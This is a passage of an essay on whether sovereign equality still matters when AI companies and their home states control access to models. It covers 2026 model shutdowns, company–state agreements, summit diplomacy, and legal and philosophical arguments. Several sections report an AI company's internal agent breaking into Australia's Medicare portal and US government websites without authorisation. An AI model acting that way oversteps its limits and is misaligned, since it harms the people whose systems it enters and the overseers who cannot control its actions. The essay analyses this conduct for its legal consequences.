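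It is much harder to find a rule that the United States broke. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, a state may generally stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise. The 1970 rule against coercion does not apply, because the Commerce Department demanded nothing from any foreign government. It might apply if Washington attached political conditions to restoring access. The sanctions on Khan came closer to coercion, because they were meant to stop certain investigations, but they targeted an official of an international organisation rather than a state.

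Trade law offers little more. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules prohibit most bans on exporting goods, but remote use of a model looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services mainly governs how a country treats foreign suppliers who want to enter its market, and has few rules on a country stopping its own suppliers from selling abroad. Both sets of rules have national security exceptions. Even a state that won its case might get no final ruling, because since December 2019 the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear appeals.

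A specific promise would help more. When the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The International Court of Justice unanimously ordered the United States to let through medicine, food and parts for civil aircraft while the case went on. Equal standing let a much weaker state obtain an order against a superpower, but it did not stop the United States from announcing the same day that it would leave the treaty.

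Foreign governments lost access to the models in June 2026, but no state lost any of the four protections. No foreign government became subject to an American court or took on a new obligation, and each kept its authority over its own territory and could protest in Washington as a legal equal. A state may answer an unfriendly but lawful act with one of its own, which lawyers call retorsion. The Netherlands and Nauru have an equal right to do this, but the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the chip industry cannot do without, while Nauru has nothing comparable to withhold.

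Even attribution would have failed if Washington had acted more quietly. On 26 June another developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown notes that the developer did so at the government's request. A foreign ministry left off such a list would struggle to show that the United States was responsible, because the company had agreed to a request rather than followed an order. Governments that want to control access without answering for it therefore have a reason to prefer requests to orders.

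### The Medicare breach under attribution and due diligence

The actions of OpenAI's agent would not count as those of the United States under any of the tests for attributing a company's conduct to a state. OpenAI is not a state organ, American law gives it no governmental authority over medical research, and nothing suggests that officials ordered the task, controlled it or later endorsed it.

The result could differ if a government agency ran the agent. International law would probably treat the system as the agency's instrument, as it would a missile or a computer virus, and the state would be responsible even if the agent had gone beyond its task. Attribution does not depend on anyone's intention. The case is harder when a ministry hires a company and the company's agent breaks into a foreign network without being told to. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on its rules,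 the question is whether conduct beyond a state's instructions was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it. A break-in would arguably be outside the mission if the ministry had asked for a report on foreign health spending, but would probably be part of it if the ministry had asked for whatever a foreign health ministry was hiding.

Even if the intrusion were attributable to a state, Australia would have to show that entering the portal broke a rule of international law. States disagree on whether one government violates another's sovereignty simply by entering its computer systems. France has said such entry can be a violation, while Britain denies that any such separate rule exists. Spying is common and no treaty generally prohibits it. The agent read files and damaged nothing of importance, so an American intelligence service that did the same might have broken Australian law without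 clearly breaking international law.

A claim that the United States had failed in due diligence would depend on three things:

- **Harm.** Albanese himself called the direct effects of the breach minor, which makes it a poor test case. The tribunal in the Trail Smelter dispute required serious consequences, proved by clear evidence.
- **Knowledge.** In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships, because it must have known of them and gave no warning. There is no sign that the US government knew about the agent in June, when OpenAI itself had not yet recorded the incident.
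- **Capacity.** The United States plainly had the power to act. A week earlier it had made a company withdraw two models within hours. The executive order of 2 June had also set up cooperation with developers on safety, but this was voluntary and concerned the deployment of models, and the agent in the Medicare case was an internal one.

Australia's claim over the June incident is therefore weak. A claim over a later, more harmful incident would be stronger, because the companies' disclosures have put the US government on notice that internal agents can break into foreign systems. If the government still required no precautions and another agent disabled a hospital network, it could not easily argue that it had been unaware of the risk. The claim would still face American opposition to a binding rule in cyberspace and the lack of a court with jurisdiction.

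Domestic law gives Australia a more direct route, because the agent entered its government's computers. Australia's main computer offences cover conduct abroad that has results in Australia, so they can apply even though OpenAI is in California. The obstacle is intention, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. Under the federal Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime only if a person means to obtain the access and knows that it is unauthorised. For a company, prosecutors must normally show that its board or senior managers had that state of mind, or that its corporate culture tolerated the offence.

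Albanese said in September that the inquiry would examine criminal charges, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported. By November, OpenAI was not going to face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

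To address this gap, the review recommends only considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A developer would commit it if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has used a similar design against foreign bribery since 2024. The design suits AI agents well because prosecutors would examine the company's precautions instead of looking for a guilty mind. It is also a domestic version of due diligence that places the duty on the company instead of its home state. The offence would come too late to apply to the June breach.

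Private claims would not fill the gap. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, mentions suing for a serious invasion of privacy, but only someone whose privacy the agent had invaded could do so.

Collecting a penalty may be harder than imposing one. American courts do not generally enforce foreign fines, so Australia could count on collecting only from OpenAI's assets and income in Australia. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that these companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Australia at least has a sizeable market and a government that OpenAI wanted to placate, whereas a country with few paying customers could pass the same law and receive only the email.

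### Whether companies or home states had the decisive power

The US government made the final decision on access in June 2026, and it set the terms on which Microsoft could deal with the prosecutor, Khan. Within those limits, the companies made choices that affected other people. Microsoft kept serving the four judges after Khan had lost his account, and Anthropic responded to an order about foreigners by cutting off Americans too. The Pentagon dispute is evidence that a company can refuse its own government as a customer, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if the government had used its compulsory powers.

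These four cases do not prove that companies are weak in relation to other states. The argument against sovereign equality is about a company that cuts off or pressures a foreign government for its own reasons, and no company did this in the four cases. Starlink in Ukraine remains the closer example. The cases are also an unusual sample, since each became public through sanctions, a quarrel or a disclosure. A company that quietly declines to offer its best model in a small country, or raises the price for a ministry that cannot switch suppliers, would probably face no inquiry or lawsuit.

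The Medicare breach also suggests a limit to the home state's control. Washington could have a model switched off in an evening, but it could act only on what it knew, and OpenAI was the first to learn what its agent had done. The company then waited about four weeks before telling the Australian government, whose systems the agent had entered. During that time, neither Australia's sovereignty nor American power over OpenAI helped Services Australia.

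## AI companies in diplomacy and the responses of weaker states, 2024–2026

Sovereign equality guarantees every state a voice only in bodies whose members are states, such as the UN General Assembly. Between 2024 and 2026, much of the diplomacy on frontier AI took place through pledges that companies signed, agreements between one company and one country, and meetings where the host chose the guests, and no state had a right to take part in any of these.

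### The Seoul commitments, 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The rest came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would measure severe risks from its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

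This was a serious promise, but each company set its own thresholds and no government could enforce them. Several signatories had published nothing when the Paris summit opened.

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration on the day the companies made their commitments, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a statement the next day. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu had made a commitment. Most UN members had no part in any of these texts. If a company broke its commitments and a small state suffered as a result, that state could complain only to the company or to the company's home government.

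### Agreements between companies and countries

Denmark sent an ambassador to the technology companies in 2017, and by 2025 the companies were sending envoys to governments. OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries that May. Its standard offer was to help a partner country build domestic data centres, provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's language and culture, and set up a joint fund for start-ups. In return, the country would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), OpenAI would work with the US government to determine where it could deploy its technology. A country that negotiates with OpenAI therefore also needs Washington's approval.

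The UAE was the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and matching Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. Britain signed a looser agreement two months later. The British technology ministry's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025) uses the word "sovereign" three times, but mostly lists things the two sides "may" do together.

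Australia signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The ministers' briefing for that day, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Australian Government, 2026), puts Anthropic's investment in Australia first among the government's aims. In the memorandum (Australian Government, 2026), Anthropic agrees to exchange technical information with Australia's AI Safety Institute and to follow the government's expectations for data centres.

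Rwanda's three-year agreement, also with Anthropic, is closer to an aid programme. Anthropic lists what it will supply, including training, free credit for government software developers and 2,000 Claude licences for teachers. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the same support but emphasises "strong country ownership" and national priorities more.

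| Agreement | What the company offers | What the state offers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the UAE, May 2025 | Data centres in Abu Dhabi; ChatGPT nationwide | Investment in American data centres | Commercial deal, dependent on US export policy |
| OpenAI and Britain, July 2025 | Information on capabilities and risks; possible investment | Help in finding uses for AI in government; possible data centre sites | Voluntary and not legally binding |
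| Anthropic and Australia, April 2026 | Technical exchanges; data on AI's economic effects; access for local researchers | Cooperation on infrastructure and on AI in the public service, with no preference in procurement | No legal effect |
| Anthropic and Rwanda, 2026 | Claude access, credit and training | Use of Claude in schools, health programmes and government | Three-year memorandum |

Either side can leave the British and Australian agreements at any time, but the consequences of leaving are less equal. If Anthropic ended its cooperation with Rwanda, government developers would have to move anything they had built on Claude to another model and find the money to run it. Anthropic would lose a small customer and some goodwill. The UAE has more bargaining power, but it could not easily recover its investment in a data centre in Texas.

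Ten weeks after signing its agreement with Australia, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the US government's orders. The agreement did not protect Australia, because it contained no promise to keep any model available, and Anthropic could not lawfully have kept such a promise anyway. A critic quoted in AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* had pointed to another gap, saying that safe models from Anthropic would not be enough if those from Google and OpenAI were unsafe. That June, OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

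Governments have reasons to prefer non-binding agreements. The Australian Government describes them as a way to set expectations and attract investment, and is open to signing others. A memorandum without legal effect also gives a company little to enforce. A binding contract might have let a foreign-owned company take Australia to arbitration under an investment treaty, in the way Arato describes.

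Some agreements reach a whole population. In January 2026, OpenAI announced an education programme for eight countries, including Estonia and Trinidad and Tobago (OpenAI, 2026). Malta, which has fewer than 600,000 people, combines a national course on AI with free access to ChatGPT Plus. In OpenAI's announcement of the Maltese scheme, George Osborne, the head of OpenAI for Countries and a former British finance minister, calls intelligence "a national utility". Governments normally control what a utility charges and stop it from abandoning its customers. Malta could hardly impose either condition on OpenAI alone, though its EU membership gives it more influence than most countries of its size.

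### The G7 lunch at Évian, June 2026

On 17 June 2026, five days after the shutdown of Anthropic's two models, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had lunch with AI executives at Évian-les-Bains in France. The best-known executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The guest list also included the heads of smaller companies, such as France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI, according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). France had invited Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea, among other countries, to parts of the summit, but most states were not represented.

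Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, treats the lunch as proof that AI companies are now "the equivalent of nation-states". President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and President Macron sat beside Amodei. Altman held what diplomats call bilateral meetings with several leaders. He, Amodei and an executive from Meta each posed with Macron in front of the French flag, in the chair a visiting president would use.

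A seat at a G7 summit gives an AI company no legal standing, because the G7 has no founding treaty and its host may invite anyone. Altman told the leaders not to hand over their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine". He also said that OpenAI was an American company under American law, and that it appreciated the sovereignty of "the democratic nations in this room". His remarks were polite, but they confirmed that American law came before the other governments' sovereignty. Those governments were already worried about this, because their countries had just lost access to two models under American law.

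The executives also proposed who should make the rules. Altman wanted an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Hassabis asked for a coalition under American leadership, that Canada supported the idea, and that the lunch produced no binding commitments. A US-led coalition of democracies would exclude China by design, and it would also leave out many poor countries that have no quarrel with the United States but nothing to contribute.

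At Évian, the executives had an hour with the people who could act on their advice. The equality of states does not guarantee a small country that access, since it gives the president of Nauru the same legal rank as the president of France but no right to a meeting with him.

### The White House accord, September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that each company should have:

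1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, and stop it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms in much the same way, and the CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) calls them voluntary. Basu's headline also compares the accord to a constitution, which is too generous because a constitution sets up institutions with power over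 the people it binds.

No foreign government signed the accord, although these companies' models run almost everywhere. The Brazilian commentator James Görgen (2026) makes this absence his main complaint in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. He objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and requires no reports to any public authority. He gives the outside auditor too little attention, because an independent check is worth having even if the board receives the result. But he is right about the lack of public reporting. If a company's agent broke into another Australian portal, the company could comply with the accord by informing its auditor and board and fixing the fault, without telling Australia.

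The companies are also preparing their own rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. Altman, who had told the G7 leaders in June not to leave decisions to the labs, told his employees that the labs would have to create this body without the government.

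OpenAI's record weakens the case for leaving incident reporting to the companies. Soon after informing Australia about the Medicare incident, it published its own reporting protocol and a list of incidents that omitted the Australian case. It had also failed to notice that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the US financial markets regulator. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions.

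### Who controls access to international bodies

In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, the American law professor Kristina Daugirdas doubts that corporations are becoming the new sovereigns. She accepts that private actors have gained a great deal of access to international organisations, citing an estimate that 56% of these organisations gave them some form of access in 1990 and more than 90% did two decades later. Private actors now take part as funders, observers and consultants, and sometimes as members of a state's own delegation. But states let them in, and her claim is about "who's really calling the shots" in practice, not only about who holds formal authority.

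The figures are less alarming than they look, because "private actors" includes charities and campaign groups as well as companies, and observer status counts as access. They fit her argument because governments can withdraw the access they have granted. Évian and the White House fit it too, since in each case a president decided which companies could attend.

Treating "states" as one group obscures the difference between Macron's government and those he did not invite. Daugirdas shows that governments as a group have not lost control to companies, but a small state has very little gatekeeping power. She also notes that some private standards now replace public regulation. If the three laboratories' standards authority ends up making the rules on incidents, governments will have no gatekeeping role.

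The UN's newest AI bodies give small states more say. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so the United States, the world's leading AI power, could not block the appointment of the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition.

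Panel members serve as individuals, so companies have no seats, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The rules exclude UN staff but not company employees. Companies can take part in the dialogue alongside universities and campaign groups, but only governments negotiated its terms. This is the arrangement Daugirdas describes, in which private actors participate and states control their access.

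Neither body can give orders to a government or a company. The panel cannot demand test results for an unreleased model, so it depends on what companies publish and what outsiders discover. It has already issued a brief on misaligned AI agents, the kind of subject companies know most about.

AI companies also asked for rules at the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Görgen. Outsiders speak there by invitation. A state that is not on the Council is not much better placed, because under Article 31 of the Charter it can join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers its interests specially affected.

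### What dependent states have done

After the June shutdown, more governments began talking about AI sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to obtain, run and govern AI without another actor's permission. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to Évian that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and that countries needed to diversify.

Earlier in June, the European Commission had already presented a technology sovereignty package intended to strengthen Europe's own AI industry, and Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Neither plan could help quickly, because any new EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and data centres take years to build. Canada's position was also less independent than its plan suggests, since it backed the US-led coalition in the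 same month. That may be a sensible precaution, but a country cannot rely on a coalition led by the US to protect it from a US order.

Smaller countries started earlier, when Singapore and Rwanda presented the AI Playbook for Small States at the UN in September 2024. They did so on behalf of the Forum of Small States, most of whose 108 members have fewer than 10 million people. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Playbook as advising small states to seek sovereignty through coalitions that pool their demand and skilled people. Rwanda has since made its own agreement with Anthropic. The two approaches are compatible, though a country that negotiates alone gives up the bargaining power it would have had in a group.

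Governments have pooled or built other resources:

- African states included sovereign computing in a joint declaration on AI.
- Singapore's SEA-LION models handle Indonesian languages better than the leading companies' models do, according to Yew and colleagues.
- South Korea began to support national models partly because OpenAI's GPT-4 had described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed territory.
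- Canada's Cohere bought the German developer Aleph Alpha in 2026 and wants to offer all G7 countries models that they can own and run themselves.

The South Korean complaint is about having a say in how the country's borders are described. A government can state its position on a border at the UN as an equal, but millions of people may now first learn about the subject from a foreign company's model. South Korea's case for a national model is weaker than it sounds, because a model that repeats the official view of a disputed territory serves the government more than it serves readers who want to know that a dispute exists.

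Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, divides AI into eight layers, including data, computing, energy, education and cyber security, and thinks most countries cannot be self-sufficient in all of them. He defines AI sovereignty as a capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. On this view, a state can increase its sovereignty without building a chip factory, for example by training people to test foreign models or by writing contracts that let it change suppliers. For a country like Rwanda, this kind of sovereignty is a more useful aim than independence. It would not have kept Fable 5 running there, but it would have made Fable 5 easier to replace.

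### Sovereignty as a service and the comparison with oil

Companies responded to the demand for AI sovereignty by selling products meant to provide it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments that every country needs "sovereign AI", which Nvidia defines as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A country can meet this definition while relying on Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Microsoft offer sovereign clouds for Europe that keep data inside the EU, and Google promotes a similar service.

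Critics call this "sovereignty-as-a-service". Yew and colleagues worry that suppliers will define sovereignty as whatever they can sell, such as encryption or local storage, and that governments will stop asking who can switch the service off or hand its data to the United States. In 2025 France's digital minister called American companies' partnerships in Europe "sovereignty-washing".

Yew and colleagues compare cloud companies with the American and British oil companies that operated in the Middle East before nationalisation. The oil companies also described their business as partnership and national progress. The American company in Saudi Arabia called itself the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, and hired historians who helped support the monarchy's claims to land. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered political disputes with mathematical formulas for calculating royalties.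 Iranians could argue about the formula, but who should control the oil was no longer open to discussion. Yew and colleagues see the same effect when a cloud company answers a question about control with a technical feature.

A second lesson comes from the 1970s, when new contracts gave producing countries formal ownership of their oil. But countries that could not examine the companies' work still had little real authority. Yew and colleagues therefore recommend that governments measure how much technology and knowledge a "sovereign" project transfers to them, and trace where their data goes.

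The analogy between AI companies and oil companies has a large gap, which its proponents acknowledge. Oil companies needed the oil under the host state's ground, whereas AI companies bring the valuable product with them. This difference affects bargaining power even more than they suggest. In 1973 oil producers could cut supplies and raise prices because their customers had no quick substitute. A state that buys AI is in the position of those customers. The nearest equivalents to the oil producers are countries that control something AI companies need, such as the Netherlands with its chip-making machines or the Gulf states with their cheap energy.

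The criticism applies much more to Abu Dhabi's cloud, which Oracle runs, than to South Korea's A.X K1, which the country can keep using even though Nvidia made the chips.

### AI blocs and the states outside them

Some governments have tried to gain control over AI by joining with companies and other governments in what Stephen Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, calls "techno-blocs". In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) explains these blocs as a response to private power. A few companies control the chips, computing and models that everyone needs, and postwar trade rules constrain states rather than firms, so governments form selective alliances that bring the firms into their own plans.

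The alliances differ according to what each government can offer. The United States and China restrict exports and support their own industries. The EU has few leading AI companies but a large market, so it requires foreign companies to follow its rules in exchange for access to that market. Gulf states offer money and energy. American rules that the Trump administration later abandoned had limited access to advanced chips for a group of countries that included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In 2025 the UAE obtained Nvidia chips after accepting American security standards and offering to finance infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's partners announced $80 billion of joint projects, including $20 billion for data centres in the United States.

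Weymouth calls the leading companies "digital warlords" that operate beyond the reach of domestic regulation. This description is hard to reconcile with the June directive and with the chip controls, which Washington imposed mainly to hold back China. Rivalry between states explains the American bloc at least as well as fear of companies does. Weymouth's explanation fits Europe better, since governments there deal with private suppliers they do not control, although Europeans now also fear the government behind those suppliers.

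He is more persuasive about the results of blocs, which he argues create a hierarchy where a few states and companies control frontier AI and the others have subordinate roles "with more limited sovereignty". States outside a bloc lose nothing in law, since an agreement between the United States and the UAE cannot bind Kenya, which did not consent to it. But the members can decide who receives chips, which security standards a buyer must meet and whose orders come first, and Kenya will have to accept those terms or go without the chips.

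Competition between blocs gives some outside states a choice. Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones, or groups of data centres, in 37 partner countries. A government that dislikes Washington's terms can ask for Beijing's, which may lead Washington to improve its offer. Chinese projects also create dependence. Huawei built facial recognition and suspect tracking into Islamabad's security system, which makes the company hard to replace. A state can also belong to more than one bloc, as long as neither side makes it choose.

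This bargaining favours countries that have money, energy, a large market or a useful location. A poor country with none of these may receive free licences, but it has little to withhold if the terms change. It does have a vote in the UN General Assembly, where the 108 members of the Forum of Small States would form a majority if they voted together. They could use that majority to ask the International Court of Justice what a home state owes to countries that rely on its AI companies, as Vanuatu's coalition did on climate change.

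## Whether sovereign equality still has a point

The case against sovereign equality rests on four premises: the principle exists to protect political communities from superior power; it works by binding the powerful, whom its makers assumed to be states; some companies now have comparable power over states; and international law does not bind those companies as it binds states. All four are at least partly true, but they prove only that the principle leaves a gap. It is still worth having because it protects political communities from powerful states, even if it does not protect them from powerful companies.

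### Writers who think the principle is failing

Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* makes the most careful case that states are losing their place. It suggests that the truly international organisations created in the twentieth century may fracture in this one, and that states may lose their pre-eminence. Much of the trouble, he argues, is that people who use AI have an interest in restraining the companies but no leverage over them, while the companies have leverage but no interest in limiting their own profits. The UN is badly placed to correct this because it is an organisation of states and often resists letting companies take part directly. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in March 2024, called on states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" not to use systems that put human rights at undue risk, but it only encouraged companies to obey the law that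 already applied to them.

Chesterman's later essay is more exact, saying that states still matter but their authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". He is reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas that repeatedly asks what "we" should do about AI. Chesterman objects that this "we" groups states with companies, which have different kinds of power and may not want to use it for the same ends. His argument supports the third and fourth premises but not the conclusion. He does not propose that states should stop being legal equals, and a government whose authority covers too little has no reason to give it up.

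Andreichyn and Demediuk (2026) go further in *The Illusion of Sovereignty*, arguing that a decision in a company's boardroom can amount to a "de facto veto" over a state's military operations. Andreichyn is a security researcher, and Demediuk used to coordinate Ukraine's cyber defence. They write that Ukrainian assault troops lost their Starlink connection in autumn 2022 as they advanced into occupied territory, and that commanders had to drive to the front line to get within radio range. They blame a deliberate limit on where the service worked and believe many people died as a result. SpaceX has called a similar report by Reuters inaccurate.

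Their evidence does not quite support their title. They credit Ukraine's survival in the first weeks of the war partly to its thousands of separate internet providers, which meant the enemy could not cut the network at a single point. They also want governments to bring the companies under control through contracts and legislation, which only a state with legal authority could do.

Claire Cutler, a Canadian political scientist, made a similar argument in *Critical reflections on the Westphalian assumptions of international law and organization* (Cutler, 2001). She wrote that companies are objects of international law but in practice behave as its subjects. She thought their legal "invisibility" made them stronger, because lawyers treat corporate decisions as private business and so keep those decisions out of politics. She also saw a growing crisis of legitimacy, but governments have continued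 to invoke sovereign equality, including in the treaty talks on companies and human rights. Her point about invisibility has held up better, since no international body could require OpenAI to explain what its agent had done in Australia.

### The republican idea of a free state

The first premise needs a theory of why superior power is objectionable. Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, developed the best-known one, which he calls republican. He holds that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. He calls this domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because everything the slave does depends on the master's goodwill.

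In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit extended this idea to states. If a government has to keep a stronger party happy, its citizens do not fully govern themselves, however democratic their own institutions are. The stronger party may be another state, an international agency or a private body such as a multinational corporation. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni also include private bodies in *What Is a Free State?* (2016), which considers how globalisation affects the freedom of states. *Free states for free citizens!?* describes the resulting position, republican internationalism. Its supporters think citizens can be free and democratic only within a state, and they want international institutions to prevent domination between states.

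Republican theory therefore supports the first premise and explains how a company could be the superior power. Lassa Oppenheim's 1905 textbook also supports this view. It defined sovereignty as authority "independent of any other earthly authority", and a company could be one of those other authorities.

But the theory also narrows the premise, because Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, assumes that the domination of a group matters only because of its effect on the individuals in it. A company that could switch off a dictator's censorship system would dominate his government, yet the people under him might lose nothing. Sovereign equality protects his government as fully as it protects a democracy, which is hard to justify on republican grounds. Sovereign equality is better justified by the other purpose Koskenniemi and Kari describe, letting nations live together when none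 can prove its moral convictions to the rest, and the rise of AI companies has not made that purpose obsolete.

### A power that companies rarely use

Technology companies have rarely cut off a foreign government for their own reasons. Apart from Starlink, one public example is Microsoft, which in September 2025 disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company said the unit had breached its terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On Pettit's theory, the rarity of such cases does not mean governments are free of the companies' power.

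Suppose a country's tax office runs on one foreign company's cloud and AI models, and moving to another supplier would take two years. The finance ministry considers taxing digital services. The company makes no threat, but officials know what it could do, and they quietly drop the plan. Nobody has broken a rule, and a court would have no threat or order to examine.

The company's commercial interests offer some protection. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawal unattractive. But the government is safe only while those interests stay the same, just as a slave is safe only while the master stays kind. To end the domination, the state would need an affordable substitute or a rule it could enforce, such as one requiring the company to give notice and reasons before withdrawing.

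The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued against Pettit that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is merely possible. Their objection has force here, because almost any supplier could in theory refuse to sell, and a government that buys its paper from one foreign mill is hardly under the mill's control. For AI, though, the two views lead to much the same questions, such as what the company would lose by withdrawing and how soon the state could replace the service. On either view, a state with a small market that is in the middle of a dispute has reason to worry, and France has less.

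Governments sometimes spend heavily to escape a power that nobody has used. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and after that it could still deny service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this spending to the mere possibility that the United States would deny them service. That is probably too simple, since Europe also wanted the industry and jobs, but few governments would have spent so much if they had fully trusted American assurances.

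Sovereign equality never removed the power of strong states either. The United States could always have invaded its smaller neighbours, but the law made invasion and the threat of it unlawful. A company that withdraws its service usually breaks no such rule, which seems to confirm the fourth premise. But under the *Nicaragua* judgment, a state that stops trading with another usually breaks no rule either. So the law usually allows both companies and governments to withhold things that others depend on. This gap existed before AI companies, but they have made it more serious, because a government can now lose in an afternoon what an embargo would have taken months to wear down.

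### Why a rule can matter when powerful states break it

The second premise credits sovereign equality with binding the powerful. Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, doubted that it had done so very reliably. Cutler quotes an essay of 1993 in which he wrote that the scope of state authority "has always been contested". In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), he separated several things that people call sovereignty:

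- legal recognition by other states;
- the exclusion of outsiders from a state's internal decisions;
- effective government at home;
- control over what crosses the borders.

A state can have one of these without the others. Krasner used "organized hypocrisy" to mean that rulers uphold a rule in public for centuries while breaking it whenever their interests require. Great powers imposed constitutions and minority treaties on new states, and creditors took control of the finances of governments that could not pay their debts. Rulers still kept seeking recognition because it brought them loans, treaties and a seat at conferences.

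Sovereign equality failed to restrain the powerful long before anyone built an AI model, so if that failure makes it pointless, it was pointless already. In Krasner's terms, a dependent state keeps its legal recognition but loses some control over what crosses its borders, and perhaps over its own decisions. But Krasner was explaining why the rule lasts, and that doesn't show it does any good. Rulers might keep a useless rule because they can't agree on another.

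Benedict Kingsbury, an international lawyer at New York University, argued in *Sovereignty and Inequality* (1998) that sovereign equality does a modest amount of good. He accepted that the principle has helped lawyers avoid thinking about inequality, because they could treat poverty as a domestic matter when each state is responsible for its own people. In a version of the article published the following year, he called formal equality a "mask" over the inequalities underneath. Even so, a very small state appears before the International Court of Justice on the same footing as the largest, groups of small states have influenced climate change negotiations, and most lawyers treat the privileges of great powers as exceptions that need explaining.

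Kingsbury feared the alternative, a "functional" view on which the state has no special claim to govern. The state would compete with international, private and local bodies, and authority over each subject would go to whichever could handle it best. He expected this to worsen inequality by weakening the restraints on coercive intervention, leaving people with less of a political arena of their own, and dividing the world into zones again. The AI companies' planned Standards Authority shows how this would work. The companies know most about incidents with AI agents, so on a functional view they should write the rules on reporting them. Australia's claim to a say rests on the agent having entered its systems, not on expertise.

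Kingsbury called sovereignty strained and flawed, and defended it only because nobody had offered a better way to manage inequality. He was writing before any company could switch off a ministry's software, but that reason still holds, since none of the writers who think the principle is failing has proposed a replacement that would give Nauru more than it has now. In *Whose Sovereignty?* (2004), the political theorist Jean Cohen agreed that globalisation had produced something new, but warned that people who dropped the concept of sovereignty would misunderstand the international society they were living in.

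### Taxing, regulating and expelling a company

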